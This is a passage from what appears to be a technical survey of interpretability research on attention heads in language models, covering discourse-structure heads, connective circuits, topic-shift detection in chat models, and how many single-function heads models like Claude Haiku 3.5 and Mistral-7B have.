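Huber and Carenini repeated the analysis on versions of BERT fine-tuned to judge reviews or to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and on versions of BART fine-tuned to summarise news or answer questions. The best head varied, but the same small group of heads stood out each time. These heads were mostly in the higher layers for groupings, but scattered throughout the model for links. Trees from the same head in two versions of a model were also more alike than trees from two different heads.

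They conclude that the discourse information is general and robust. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because every version of BERT started from the same weights, as did every version of BART. Fine-tuning can leave attention largely unchanged, as it did for BERT-base's attention to negation cues in Zhao and Bethard's control task. Comparing BERT models trained from different random starting points would give better evidence, but their heads would first have to be matched by behavior, because heads with the same number don't correspond across separate training runs.

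### Chats with several speakers

In *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to STAC, a collection of chats between players of an online trading game. They deleted all links from a later message back to an earlier one, since a message cannot depend on a later one. They also fine-tuned BART to put shuffled conversations back in order, which should reward attention to how messages fit together.

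Finding the best of 192 heads normally requires annotated chats. Li and colleagues proposed choosing a head without any, using a score they call Dependency Attention Support. (Its abbreviation, DAS, is also the abbreviation of Distributed Alignment Search, the unrelated method for swapping parts of a vector in the Gemma experiments.) Dependency Attention Support is the average strength of the links in the tree that a head produces:

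$$\text{support}(T) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} S_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units. In the clay example, the support is 0.75 divided by 3, or 0.25. They either used the head with the highest average support over all chats or chose one separately for each chat. The table gives F1 scores for the links.

| How the links were chosen | BART | BART trained to reorder STAC chats |
|---|---|---|
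| Each message linked to the one before | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| One head for all chats, by support | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| A head for each chat, by support | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| One head, using 50 annotated chats | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Best head on the test chats | 57.6 | 59.5 |

The best head in ordinary BART beat the chain by less than one point, while a parser trained on annotated chats scored 73.8. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, which cannot produce crossing links or give a message two parents. On the 48 test chats whose true structure has neither, the best head in BART scored 64.8, against 62.0 for the chain, and the reordering training raised BART's score to 68.6.

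The best heads were in the deeper layers, and the best one was in the same position in BART and in two versions of it trained to reorder conversations. Selecting heads by support never found that head, but the heads it selected ranked in the top 10% in all three models, or about the top 19 of 192. Support is a useful shortcut, but it measures how strongly a head's attention favors the tree built from it, not whether that tree is correct. A head that attended only to the previous message would score high for a tree that links each message to the one before it.

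The shortcut also fails in DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on conversations. Its best head scored 56.2, but the head with the most support scored only 42.7. One possible reason is the attention sink at the first token, which could give strong support to a tree that attaches every later message to the opening one.

The heads' ability to link messages that are not neighbours is better evidence that they capture some structure, because the chain misses all of these links. BART's head found 20% of them, and 41% of the non-neighbouring links it proposed were correct. It still had trouble with very simple cases. In one chat, a player asks whether anyone has ore and offers wood, and three others reply with some version of "no, sorry". The method linked each message to the one before it, so it attached refusals to other refusals, and only one of its four links was correct.

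These scores do not show how a head behaves when the topic changes. The method has to attach every message to something, so it would link messages across a topic shift as readily as anywhere else. That link might be unusually weak, which researchers could check on a dataset Xu and colleagues used, made by joining separate conversations end to end. Li and colleagues did not test this because they were looking only for links.

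Both tree studies also show only that some heads' attention correlates with structure that people have annotated. Neither study changed a head to see whether the model's output depended on that head.

### *Discursive Circuits*: from "so" to "but"

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) did intervene on a model, GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They gave it a choice between two ways to finish a sentence. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The two prompts have the same options and differ only in the connective, so they form a contrastive pair suitable for patching.

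Miao and Kan built 27,754 such pairs from four annotated collections. The first half of each sentence and its original ending came from real text, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative ending. GPT-2 could not do the task at first. After training to choose between two endings, it scored 46% with the original connectives and 58% with the substitutes. It reached 80% on both only after further training on the task itself. The circuits therefore describe a model trained for this purpose, not GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.

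Their unit of analysis is the edge, a connection that carries one component's output to the input of a later one. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated its effect with a method called edge attribution patching:

$$g(e) \approx \left(z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}\right)\cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of the component at the start of the edge, and $L$ is the model's preference for the original ending, measured as a logit difference. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ gives the change in $L$ for a small change in the input to the component at the end of the edge. In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, if the outputs differ by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), the estimate is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Patching that edge from the "so" prompt into the "but" prompt should then move the model 0.8 logits towards "he goes to the canteen".

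Miao and Kan ranked the edges by this estimate and then patched the top ones together. They measured the result as faithfulness, the logit difference after patching divided by the full model's difference on the original prompt. If the logit difference in favor of "he goes to the canteen" is 7 on the original prompt and patching brings it to 6.3 on the "but" prompt, faithfulness is 90%. Averaged over 13 relations, patching about 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections, gave a faithfulness of roughly 90%. Patching the same number of random edges had almost no effect.

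This is a sufficiency test, which gives much stronger evidence than a match between attention and annotated trees. It is less clear that the circuits are specific to discourse. As a comparison, Miao and Kan tested the circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary, and it restored about 50%. For two relations, conjunction ("and") and equivalence ("in other words"), it did at least as well as the discourse circuits. Circuits for different relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges. Some of the shared edges may only handle the format, in which the model must look back at two options and choose one.

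The circuits transferred well to other ways of annotating discourse. Miao and Kan found them in sentences labelled under the Penn Discourse Treebank system, which marks relations one at a time and does not build a tree. They then tested them on a newer collection with the same labels, on texts labelled under RST, and on the STAC game chats, which use a third labelling system. At about 200 edges, the transferred circuits worked nearly as well as circuits found in the new data. Transfer was weakest on STAC, with only about 50% faithfulness at 100 edges. The circuits therefore probably don't depend on one set of labels or one style of writing, but they may still depend on the prompt format, which was the same in every test.

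### Were any heads named?

Individual heads appear in *Discursive Circuits* only as the ends of edges. One edge, from L19H9 to L21H1, was among the first 30 edges of a circuit found in the game chats but not among the first 30 of the corresponding newspaper circuit. Miao and Kan had also traced circuits for five features of language, and only the circuit for coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to) contained this edge. This is a clue to what the two heads do, but Miao and Kan did not examine where either head attends or switch either one off.

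Negation was another of the five features, and its circuit overlapped heavily with the circuits for most discourse relations. This overlap doesn't show that GPT-2 uses negation heads to follow a discussion. The negation circuit came from prompts such as "He expected an easy task, but it was", where the right next word was "not". The model had to produce a negation after "but", whereas the studies in earlier sections tested what a model does with a "not" already in the prompt. Many of the discourse prompts also depend on words like "but", so some of the overlap comes from the choice of prompts. GPT-4o-mini's instructions for writing the endings of contrasts even suggested using negation.

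The pairs do not isolate a change of topic either, because they are still about Bob's hunger and the canteen whether the connective is "so" or "but". A test of topic shifts would need pairs that change the subject but otherwise differ as little as possible, such as "Bob is hungry. Also," and "Bob is hungry. Anyway," with one ending about lunch and another about the weather.

### "So" and "yet" in Llama 3 and Mistral

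Bhattacharyya and Wein ran a similar experiment in *For What Reason?* (2026) on newer models, the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet" instead of "so". Without worked examples, Llama reached an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80, so they did not need special training for the task.

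Patching attention at the word "so" or "yet" changed Llama's answer only in the early to middle layers. Patching attention at the last token had an effect in somewhat later layers, and replacing the whole residual stream there flipped the answer from about layer 15. The connective's effect seems to move from its own position to the end of the prompt. In a closely related Llama model, the effect of "not" reaches the end of the prompt near layer 14. Both results may reflect a general stage at which these models gather information for an answer, in which case neither is evidence of heads reserved for negation or for contrast.

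Bhattacharyya and Wein also compared the 1,000 most important edges for prompts with and without worked examples. Only 51% were the same, and only 33.9% for sentences with negative verbs, such as "She breaks rules". This fits a warning in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) that circuits found by patching can depend strongly on the dataset, the measure and the contrast. The 200 edges in GPT-2 may likewise depend partly on Miao and Kan's prompts.

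Bhattacharyya and Wein trained probes on the output of every head in Llama. Probes on two heads in layer 3, L3H12 and L3H20, predicted "able" or "unable" almost perfectly at the position of "so" or "yet". With a verb like "studied", a probe can do this just by detecting which of the two words is present. With "breaks rules" the right answers swap, so the probe would also need information about the verb. Neither case shows that Llama uses the information in these heads. Bhattacharyya and Wein patched whole layers, not single heads, so the next step would be to patch the output of L3H12 or L3H20 alone from a "so" sentence into its "yet" counterpart.

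## GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and chat models: keeping and dropping a topic

No study seems to have found an attention head that tracks topic shifts and tested it with an intervention. Searches up to December 2026 for topic-boundary heads, context-switch heads and segment heads found only related work, though a study could describe such a head under another name. The closest evidence comes from heads that average recent words or attend to relevant passages, and from tests of whether chat models drop an old topic.

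### Heads that follow a segment

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, trained BERT to find topic boundaries. The model takes the text on either side of a possible boundary and predicts whether the topic changes there. They used gradients to estimate how much each head mattered, then inspected the three most important heads in each layer on five examples. In some of these heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, each word attended only to words on its own side of the boundary.

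These heads attend within one side of the boundary, but this doesn't show that they detect a change of topic, because the input already separates the two sides. In a version of BERT trained to summarise, similar heads attended within a single sentence. Other important heads attended from a word to its repeats. These seem more promising candidates for detecting topic shifts, because a new topic usually brings new vocabulary, but they were more prominent in the summarising model than in the one trained on topics.

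*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) provides causal evidence from a related task. Six people speak in turn in a recording, and the model has to describe what one of them talks about. Three audio language models described the right speaker in only 6 to 16% of trials. When Das steered the attention of 100 heads in each model towards one speaker's segment and away from the other five, the models described that speaker in 90.7 to 99.0% of trials. Das also selected heads in text-only models, using a written version of the task, and steered the heads in the same positions in the audio models. This worked in 80.8 to 95.0% of trials, so the audio models probably inherited much of this ability from text. But Das supplied the start and end of every segment, so the heads did not have to detect changes of speaker.

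Das also compared two ways of choosing heads, which matter for any search for a topic head:

$$\text{mass}(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} A_{ii}, \qquad \text{selectivity}(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{A_{ii}}{\sum_j A_{ij}}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to segment $j$ when the question is about segment $i$. A head that always gives 15% to each of the six segments has a mass of 0.15 and a selectivity of 0.17, which is the chance level. A head that gives 5% to the right segment and 0.2% to each of the others has a mass of 0.05 and a selectivity of 0.83. A ranking by mass puts the first head higher, even though only the second gives more attention to the segment the question is about.

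In one of the audio models, Ultravox, the rankings by mass and by selectivity shared only 4 of their top 100 heads. Steering the heads with the highest mass worked in 1.7% of trials, compared with 99.0% for the most selective heads. The two sets were also about 17 layers apart, so depth could explain some of the difference. In the other two audio models, steering heads chosen by mass worked far better than steering random ones.

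### Six GPT-2 heads that average recent words

Six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, counting from 0) average roughly the last 50 tokens. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* splits the attention of each head into two factors:

$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}$$

Here $p_i$ depends on how far back token $i$ is, and $c_i$ depends on which word it is. In these heads, $p_i$ falls slowly with distance and $c_i$ has less influence. The split is approximate and typically misplaces about 5% of a head's attention.

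Together, the six heads produce something close to a "bag of words", a record of which words have appeared recently but not their order. Neurons in the first MLP layer can detect the topic from this record. The author found about 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons that respond strongly to the bag of words. Most of these respond to a recognisable topic, language or sentiment. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour" and "London" raise its activation, while "favor" and "Texas" lower it.

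An old topic fades from such an average as new tokens arrive. Suppose a long discussion of a tax return switches to pasta, and each token gets 2% less weight than the one after it. After $n$ tokens about pasta, the tokens about the tax return make up $0.98^n$ of the average.

| Tokens since the change | Old topic's share (%) | New topic's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 82 | 18 |
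| 35 | 49 | 51 |
| 50 | 36 | 64 |
| 100 | 13 | 87 |
| 150 | 5 | 95 |

This can happen without any head detecting the change. The average moves only 2% of the remaining distance with each token, so a neuron that was active whenever tax words made up at least half of the average would stay active for the first 34 tokens about pasta. The word "anyway" would not speed this up, because it would enter the average like any other word. A real detector would instead respond sharply at the change.

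A first-layer head also can't easily detect a change of topic, because it receives each earlier token only as a word and a position, with no information about the surrounding words. A later layer could detect the change by comparing the long average with a shorter one, which could come from three other first-layer heads that attend mainly to about the last five tokens. It is unknown whether GPT-2 makes this comparison. The post relies on weights and attention patterns, so it also doesn't show how much GPT-2's predictions depend on the six heads.

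### Contextual heads in Llama 3.2

After a change of topic, a model has to attend to the new material and ignore the old. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, studied a similar problem in the 3-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.2. They gave the model a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and scored each head by its attention to that document:

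$$S_C = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}$$

$R$ is the set of tokens in the model's answer, and $C$ is the set of tokens in the relevant document. Of the 672 heads, only 2 scored above 0.2 and 37 scored above 0.1. Most of those 37 were in layers 8 to 18 of 28 (counting from 0). Zhu and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads.

This score measures mass. The reported averages also give a rough measure of selectivity, the relevant document's share of the attention a head gives to all 20 documents.

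| Head | Attention to the relevant document (%) | Attention to the other 19 (%) | Relevant document's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L13H23 | 20.9 | 51.6 | 29 |
| L12H1 | 20.3 | 56.8 | 26 |
| L15H18 | 19.9 | 42.3 | 32 |
| L15H22 | 19.5 | 39.1 | 33 |
| L14H2 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 35 |

All five heads are far above the 5% expected if attention were spread evenly over the documents. But the two highest-scoring heads are the least selective, and L14H2, which ranks fifth, is the most selective.

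The heads' attention also differs between right and wrong answers. When the model answered correctly, L13H23 gave 29.0% of its attention to the relevant document and 12.5% to the irrelevant document it attended to most. When the model was wrong, the figures were 10.6% and 20.2%.

To test whether this attention matters, Zhu and colleagues changed a head's share of attention to the relevant document from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled the rest. With $\tau = 0.1$, a head that gave the document 20% of its attention would give it 85%. Applying this to the top 20 heads raised the model's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.916, higher than its accuracy with the relevant document alone (0.847). Reducing these heads' attention to the document lowered accuracy to as low as 0.320, close to the 0.276 the model scored without the document.

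Sets of fewer than 20 random heads had almost no effect, although Zhu and colleagues tested them at a weaker setting ($\tau = 0.3$) than the one that produced 0.916. The contextual heads can control which document the model uses, but the experiment doesn't show that they find the relevant document themselves, since the researchers specified it.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed this help. For each head, they trained two fixed vectors, called focus directions, and added one to the head's queries and the other to its keys. The vectors were the same for every prompt, so they carried no information about which document was relevant. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1% at the best setting and fell to 45.8% when the vectors were too strong. The heads can therefore pick out the right document to some extent, but much less than the first result suggests.

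The focus directions drew the extra attention to relevant context mainly from the attention sink. Attention to the irrelevant documents stayed about the same or rose slightly, whereas a model that has to drop an old topic needs to pay less attention to it.

On a broad set of long-document tasks, the gains were small and uneven. This Llama model's average score rose from 54.30 to at most 54.58 with 32,000 tokens of text, and it fell in every setting with 64,000 tokens.

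Only five of this model's top 20 contextual heads are also among its top 20 retrieval heads, which copy words from the input into the answer. Neither list identifies topic heads. A search system selected the irrelevant documents for the same question, so many were probably on the same subject as the relevant one. The contextual heads may pick out the passage with the answer, but this doesn't test whether they respond to a change of subject within a conversation.

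### A theory of topic changes in one attention layer

The opposite problem is a model that changes the subject without a cue from the user. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, worked out when this can happen in a model with a single attention layer. The model can predict only words that are already in the input. It chooses the word whose copies together receive the most attention from the last word:

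$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \sum_{i\,:\,x_i = w} a_i$$

They define a topic as a set of graphs, one for each possible last word. Each graph ranks the other words by priority. An arrow from "soup" to "salt" means that "soup" was the right next word in a training text that also contained "salt". If arrows lead from "soup" to "salt" but not back, "soup" has the higher priority. If they lead both ways, even through other words, the two have equal priority.

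Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez then compare a model trained on one topic with a model trained on two. The second model changes the topic if its prediction differs from the first model's, unless the first model's prediction is now merely tied with others, which they call ambiguous.

Take the input "soup salt salt salt", with invented attention weights:

| Training topics | Attention to "soup" | Attention to each "salt" | Total for "salt" | Prediction |
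|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 | soup |
| Recipes and tax | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | salt |

"Soup" gets more attention than any single "salt" in both models. Theorem 2, the first of the paper's new theorems, shows that learning a second topic never reverses the priority of two words from the input's topic, although it can make them equal. The prediction still changes here because the gap has narrowed and "salt" occurs three times. By Theorem 3, the topic can change only if some lower-priority word occurs more often than each of the top-priority words.

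Theorem 4 states that the chance of a topic change falls to zero as the input gets longer, if the words are drawn at random and each top-priority word is more likely than any lower-priority word. This happens because the word counts settle near their expected proportions. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one outnumbers the other in about 32% of five-word inputs but in only about 2% of 101-word inputs. The theorem also states that having more top-priority words doesn't make Theorem 3's requirement easier to meet, since a lower-priority word has to outnumber all of them.

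The proofs apply to a narrow idea of a topic change. In the example, "salt" counts as one, even though it is a cooking word and was already in the input. Most people would call it changing the subject if the model produced text about a tax return that the input did not mention, but the model could never do this.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez looked for the same trends in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They used 100 research papers from March 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model continued the opening of a paper's abstract twice, once with excerpts from that paper and once with excerpts from a second paper added. The two continuations became more alike as the opening grew from 10 to 150 words, and they were no less alike for papers on more ambiguous topics.

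This agrees with Theorem 4 but only weakly supports the theory. A longer opening gives the two runs more text in common, so their continuations should become more similar under almost any theory. The second paper was in the prompt, whereas the theorems concern a second topic learned in training. The experiment also did not measure attention, so it provides no evidence about particular heads.

### Noticing a new topic and dropping the old one

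In most conversations, the user changes the subject. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, tested how well ten models from 2024 and 2025 handle these changes. They made conversations by joining the opening turns of one existing conversation to the opening turns of another. The user's first message after the join is a pivot, and the user's other messages are refinements of the current topic. At each user message, the model had to answer, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages that were relevant.

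At a pivot, the correct list of earlier messages is empty, so the over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which the model listed at least one. The table gives results for conversations made from TopiOCQA, a collection of factual questions and answers. The last two columns are for a version in which pivots start with a cue such as "switching gears".

| Model | F1 for pivots | Over-carry (%) | F1 with a cue | Over-carry with a cue (%) |
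|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2 | 0.699 | 87.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 78.1 | 0.591 | 83.7 |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 44.6 | 0.645 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2 | 0.708 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3 | 0.977 | 0.0 |

Detecting a new topic and dropping the old one appear to be separate skills. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini detected pivots about equally well, but Llama carried over old messages twice as often. The cue improved detection for both Llama and Gemma, but Llama's over-carry rate barely changed and Gemma's rose.

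Llama also carried over old messages at pivots it had recognised. The 625 conversations had 5,700 scored messages, so about 11% of the messages were pivots. Given that share, Llama's F1 scores of 0.622 for pivots and 0.936 for refinements imply that it recognised roughly 80% of the pivots and raised about as many false alarms as it had correct detections. If it also listed old messages at 88.2% of pivots, it must have both recognised the pivot and listed old messages at about two thirds of them or more.

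By the same calculation, Phi-4 seems to have caught nearly every pivot despite its low F1, but it also labelled around two in five refinements as pivots. Its near-perfect over-carry rate may come from a tendency to treat messages as unrelated, and Sinha and colleagues did not score models for leaving out context they needed.

They also tested the models on casual chats between people with invented personalities. Without a cue, GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 for pivots of the ten models (0.812), but it listed old messages at every pivot. Some of this may be a matter of judgment, since an earlier remark about someone's life can seem relevant to almost any later small talk.

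In a third version, the pivot came anywhere from the 2nd to the 20th user message. Most models were worse at detecting later pivots, but detection worsened more slowly for the models with step-by-step reasoning.

The over-carry rate depends on which messages the models listed, which may not match the ones they used. Llama could list an old message that had no effect on its answer, or list none even though the old topic affected the answer. Researchers can settle this for any open model by measuring how much the old messages influence the answer.

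*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behavior in one turn carries over to the next. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, but 33% of the time after answering it. False statements carried over less than refusals. The residual streams for refusing and answering were also further apart than those for making and not making false statements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved largely like the open models.

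The carry-over weakened when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each conversation jumped between unrelated topics. A change of topic may help reset a model's behavior. However, some of the drop could come from the unshuffled conversations having similar questions next to each other, since a model would often treat similar questions the same way even if it answered each one alone. Simhi and colleagues also took their internal measurements from the whole residual stream, not from single heads.

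*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models tend to repeat their previous answer in long exchanges, just as strongly when the earlier conversation is misleading as when it is sound. The finding is about conversations that spread a single task over several turns. If this tendency extends to changes of topic, it would help explain how a model can correctly label a message as a pivot and still draw on material from the earlier topic.

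### How to test for a topic-shift head

A test needs conversations that differ in little except whether the topic changes. Each could end with the question "How long will it take?"

| First message | Second message | New topic? | Cue word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I posted my tax return today. | Anyway, I'm boiling the pasta. | Yes | Yes |
| I posted my tax return today. | I'm boiling the pasta. | Yes | No |
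| I bought some fresh pasta today. | Anyway, I'm boiling the pasta. | No | Yes |
| I bought some fresh pasta today. | I'm boiling the pasta. | No | No |

A topic-shift head should respond to the second message in the first two conversations but not in the others. A head that responds only to "anyway" would pick out the first and third. A topic-shift head should also respond similarly whether the subject moves from pasta to tax or from football to law. Otherwise it may only be detecting words about pasta or tax. Ranking heads by how much their attention changes with the topic would avoid the weakness that Das found in rankings by mass.

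The next step is to measure how much the old topic still influences the answer. A researcher could keep the message about boiling pasta and replace the earlier one about tax with one about football:

$$\text{carry-over} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid \text{tax, pasta})\,\big\|\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{football, pasta})\big)$$

The result is zero if the old topic makes no difference to the answer. Replacing the candidate head's output with its average should raise this number if dropping old topics depends on that head. In the conversations that stay on pasta, the same ablation should change little, and the fact that the pasta is fresh should still affect the answer.

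*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes two further tests. The first switches the head off, then restores its normal output at chosen positions in the same prompt. This can show where the model depends on the head, but not what information the head carries. The second is a sufficiency patch between two matched prompts.

In this test, the researcher would take the head's output from a conversation that moved from tax to pasta and insert it into one that was about pasta throughout. If the output means "drop what came before", the model should stop using the earlier detail that the pasta is fresh, and the cooking time it gives would move from about three minutes towards the ten that dried pasta needs. A head that passed the ablation test but failed this one might only be helping the model process the latest message.

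The comparison with random heads needs several random sets, drawn from the same layers as the candidate. When Das drew five such sets, accuracy varied between them by 64 percentage points in one model and by only 2.5 in another. The final test should also use fresh conversations, as Huang recommends.

Finally, the researcher should ask the model whether the topic has changed, and check whether the ablation affects this answer as well as the carry-over from the old topic. Llama 3.1 often recognised a change of topic but still listed old messages, so different heads may be responsible for recognising the change and for dropping the old topic.

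## Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral: what heads do on ordinary text

Most studies in earlier sections used prompts written for one task, such as finishing "The bird can not". These prompts can show that a head contributes to the task, but not what else it does. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual procedure of picking a task, looking for the heads that matter for it and naming them after the task.

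*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) gives an example of how such a name can mislead. When the model classified suspicious web addresses, L14H11 attended from the last token only to the word "Phishing". On other datasets, its attention followed no clear pattern. A researcher who had only the first dataset could reasonably have called it a phishing head.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

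*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for studying heads on a broad sample of text. It shows the passages where a given head is most active and the tokens the head attends between. It can also break an attention score down into pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the token the head attends to. The researchers tried it on several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

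Earlier Anthropic research had identified one early-layer head as a line-width head. It attends from each newline to the previous one and, together with heads that count characters, computes the line's length. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head attend between pieces of numbers and long words that Claude's tokenizer had split. In "1776", it attends from "776" back to "1", and in "interpretability", from "ability" back to "interpret".

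To check that the three behaviors differ inside the head, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters for the three behaviors, and few of the passages examined showed any other behavior. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs. Nobody has yet done the more direct test of building three heads that each do one job and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

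Even the description of a single function can be slightly wrong. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and features had not suggested a cutoff, so anyone relying on the description "joins split years" would have been wrong about 1987 to 1999.

A head can do several jobs without interference between them because it can write to many directions in the residual stream. Later layers can read line widths from some directions and years from others. A single neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

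The second head seems to have fewer functions than its examples suggest. Kamath and colleagues found it using multiple-choice questions, such as one asking when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945, and the head attended there from the end of the prompt and copied the option's letter. But in HeadVis, none of the passages where the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question.

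Luger and colleagues found a common pattern in other passages, including a dialogue between two speakers. The head's OV circuit always copied what the head attended to. Its QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to mention it. This time, the vectors formed one continuous cloud.

But each kind of text activated different features, so the head might still have many jobs that only look alike. To test this, the researchers passed the features through the head's key weights. Features that had been nearly unrelated in the residual stream ended up close together, which suggests the head treats different kinds of relevant content in the same way. The same test on the line-width head's year features found only other features about years.

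Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they are not fully convinced. They studied only a handful of examples, and the description is too loose to test properly, since "relevant content" could fit almost any useful attention. A head like this could also be mistaken for a negation head. When the answer depends on "not", that word is relevant content, and a head that carries it to the end of the prompt would pass many of the tests for negation.

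The third head attends mostly between names of places and people. Its strongest examples had no obvious pattern, so Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences to test a guess. Each sentence listed five cities and said they were all in one country, but one was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do so about 20% of the time.

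The head's weights show why. After subtracting the average query and the average key, Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of cities:

$$\cos\left(q_{\text{country}} - \bar{q},\; k_{\text{city}} - \bar{k}\right)$$

The average was −0.47 for cities in that country and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the relation. On these sentences, the head avoids the cities that belong more than it looks for the odd one out.

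On real text the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others had places from one region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08, as the pattern predicts. But with 51 other African countries in its place, the median was only 0.27, so the pattern explains the low figure for Zambia better than the high one for Ivory Coast.

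They conclude that they have isolated only part of what this head does with places. The 98% measures how reliably the head behaves this way on suitable sentences, not how often such sentences occur in ordinary text or what the head does the rest of the time. Negation tests built from a few templates have the same limitation. A head that responds to things that don't belong might also respond when a conversation changes topic, but they did not test this.

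### A census of Mistral-7B

These three heads may not be typical. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels, each 2,048 tokens long. At 102,400 positions, Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or an earlier occurrence of the current word.

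The census leaves out attention to sinks, which made up 60% of the total. Sinks here include the first 64 tokens of each passage, all newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of the attention in a passage. The table groups the remaining attention.

| What the heads attended to | Share of attention outside sinks (%) |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5 |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4 |
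| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3 |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, or a token beside one | 5.9 |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and brackets | 5.8 |

Distant function words, such as articles and commas, did not fit any of the twelve operations. A head's purity is the share of its attention that goes to its main operation:

$$\mathrm{purity}(h) = \max_{o}\, \frac{m_{h,o}}{m_h}$$

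Here $m_{h,o}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to operation $o$, and $m_h$ is all its attention outside sinks. Oskin classed 1 head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. In the median head, the main operation received only 23% of the attention. Counting distant function words as another operation changed the totals to 1 near-pure, 91 mixed and 932 diffuse. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once.

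That conclusion depends on the categories, which mostly record where a token is or whether it matches another token. Suppose a head only attended from each negated word to its "not". The "not" might be the previous token 40% of the time, two to eight tokens back 45% of the time, and further away otherwise. The head's purity would be 45%, even though it performed only one function.

The census could also make the opposite mistake, so that a head with three jobs looks almost pure. If Mistral had a head like the line-width head, the census would count joining split years and joining split words as the same operation, reading the previous token. It would leave out the head's attention to newlines because it treats newlines as sinks.

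The result also depends on how broad the categories are. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as attending almost entirely to nearby text. The census is therefore good evidence that few heads in Mistral attend in just one positional pattern, but it doesn't show how many have just one job. Oskin also didn't switch any heads off, so the census measures where heads attend, not how much they affect the model's output.

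### Sorting GPT-2's heads by meaning

The survey of GPT-2 small by Kissane and colleagues avoided the problem of position because it used features that respond to meaning and grammar. It still identified only 14 of the model's heads, about 10%, as candidates for having a single function.

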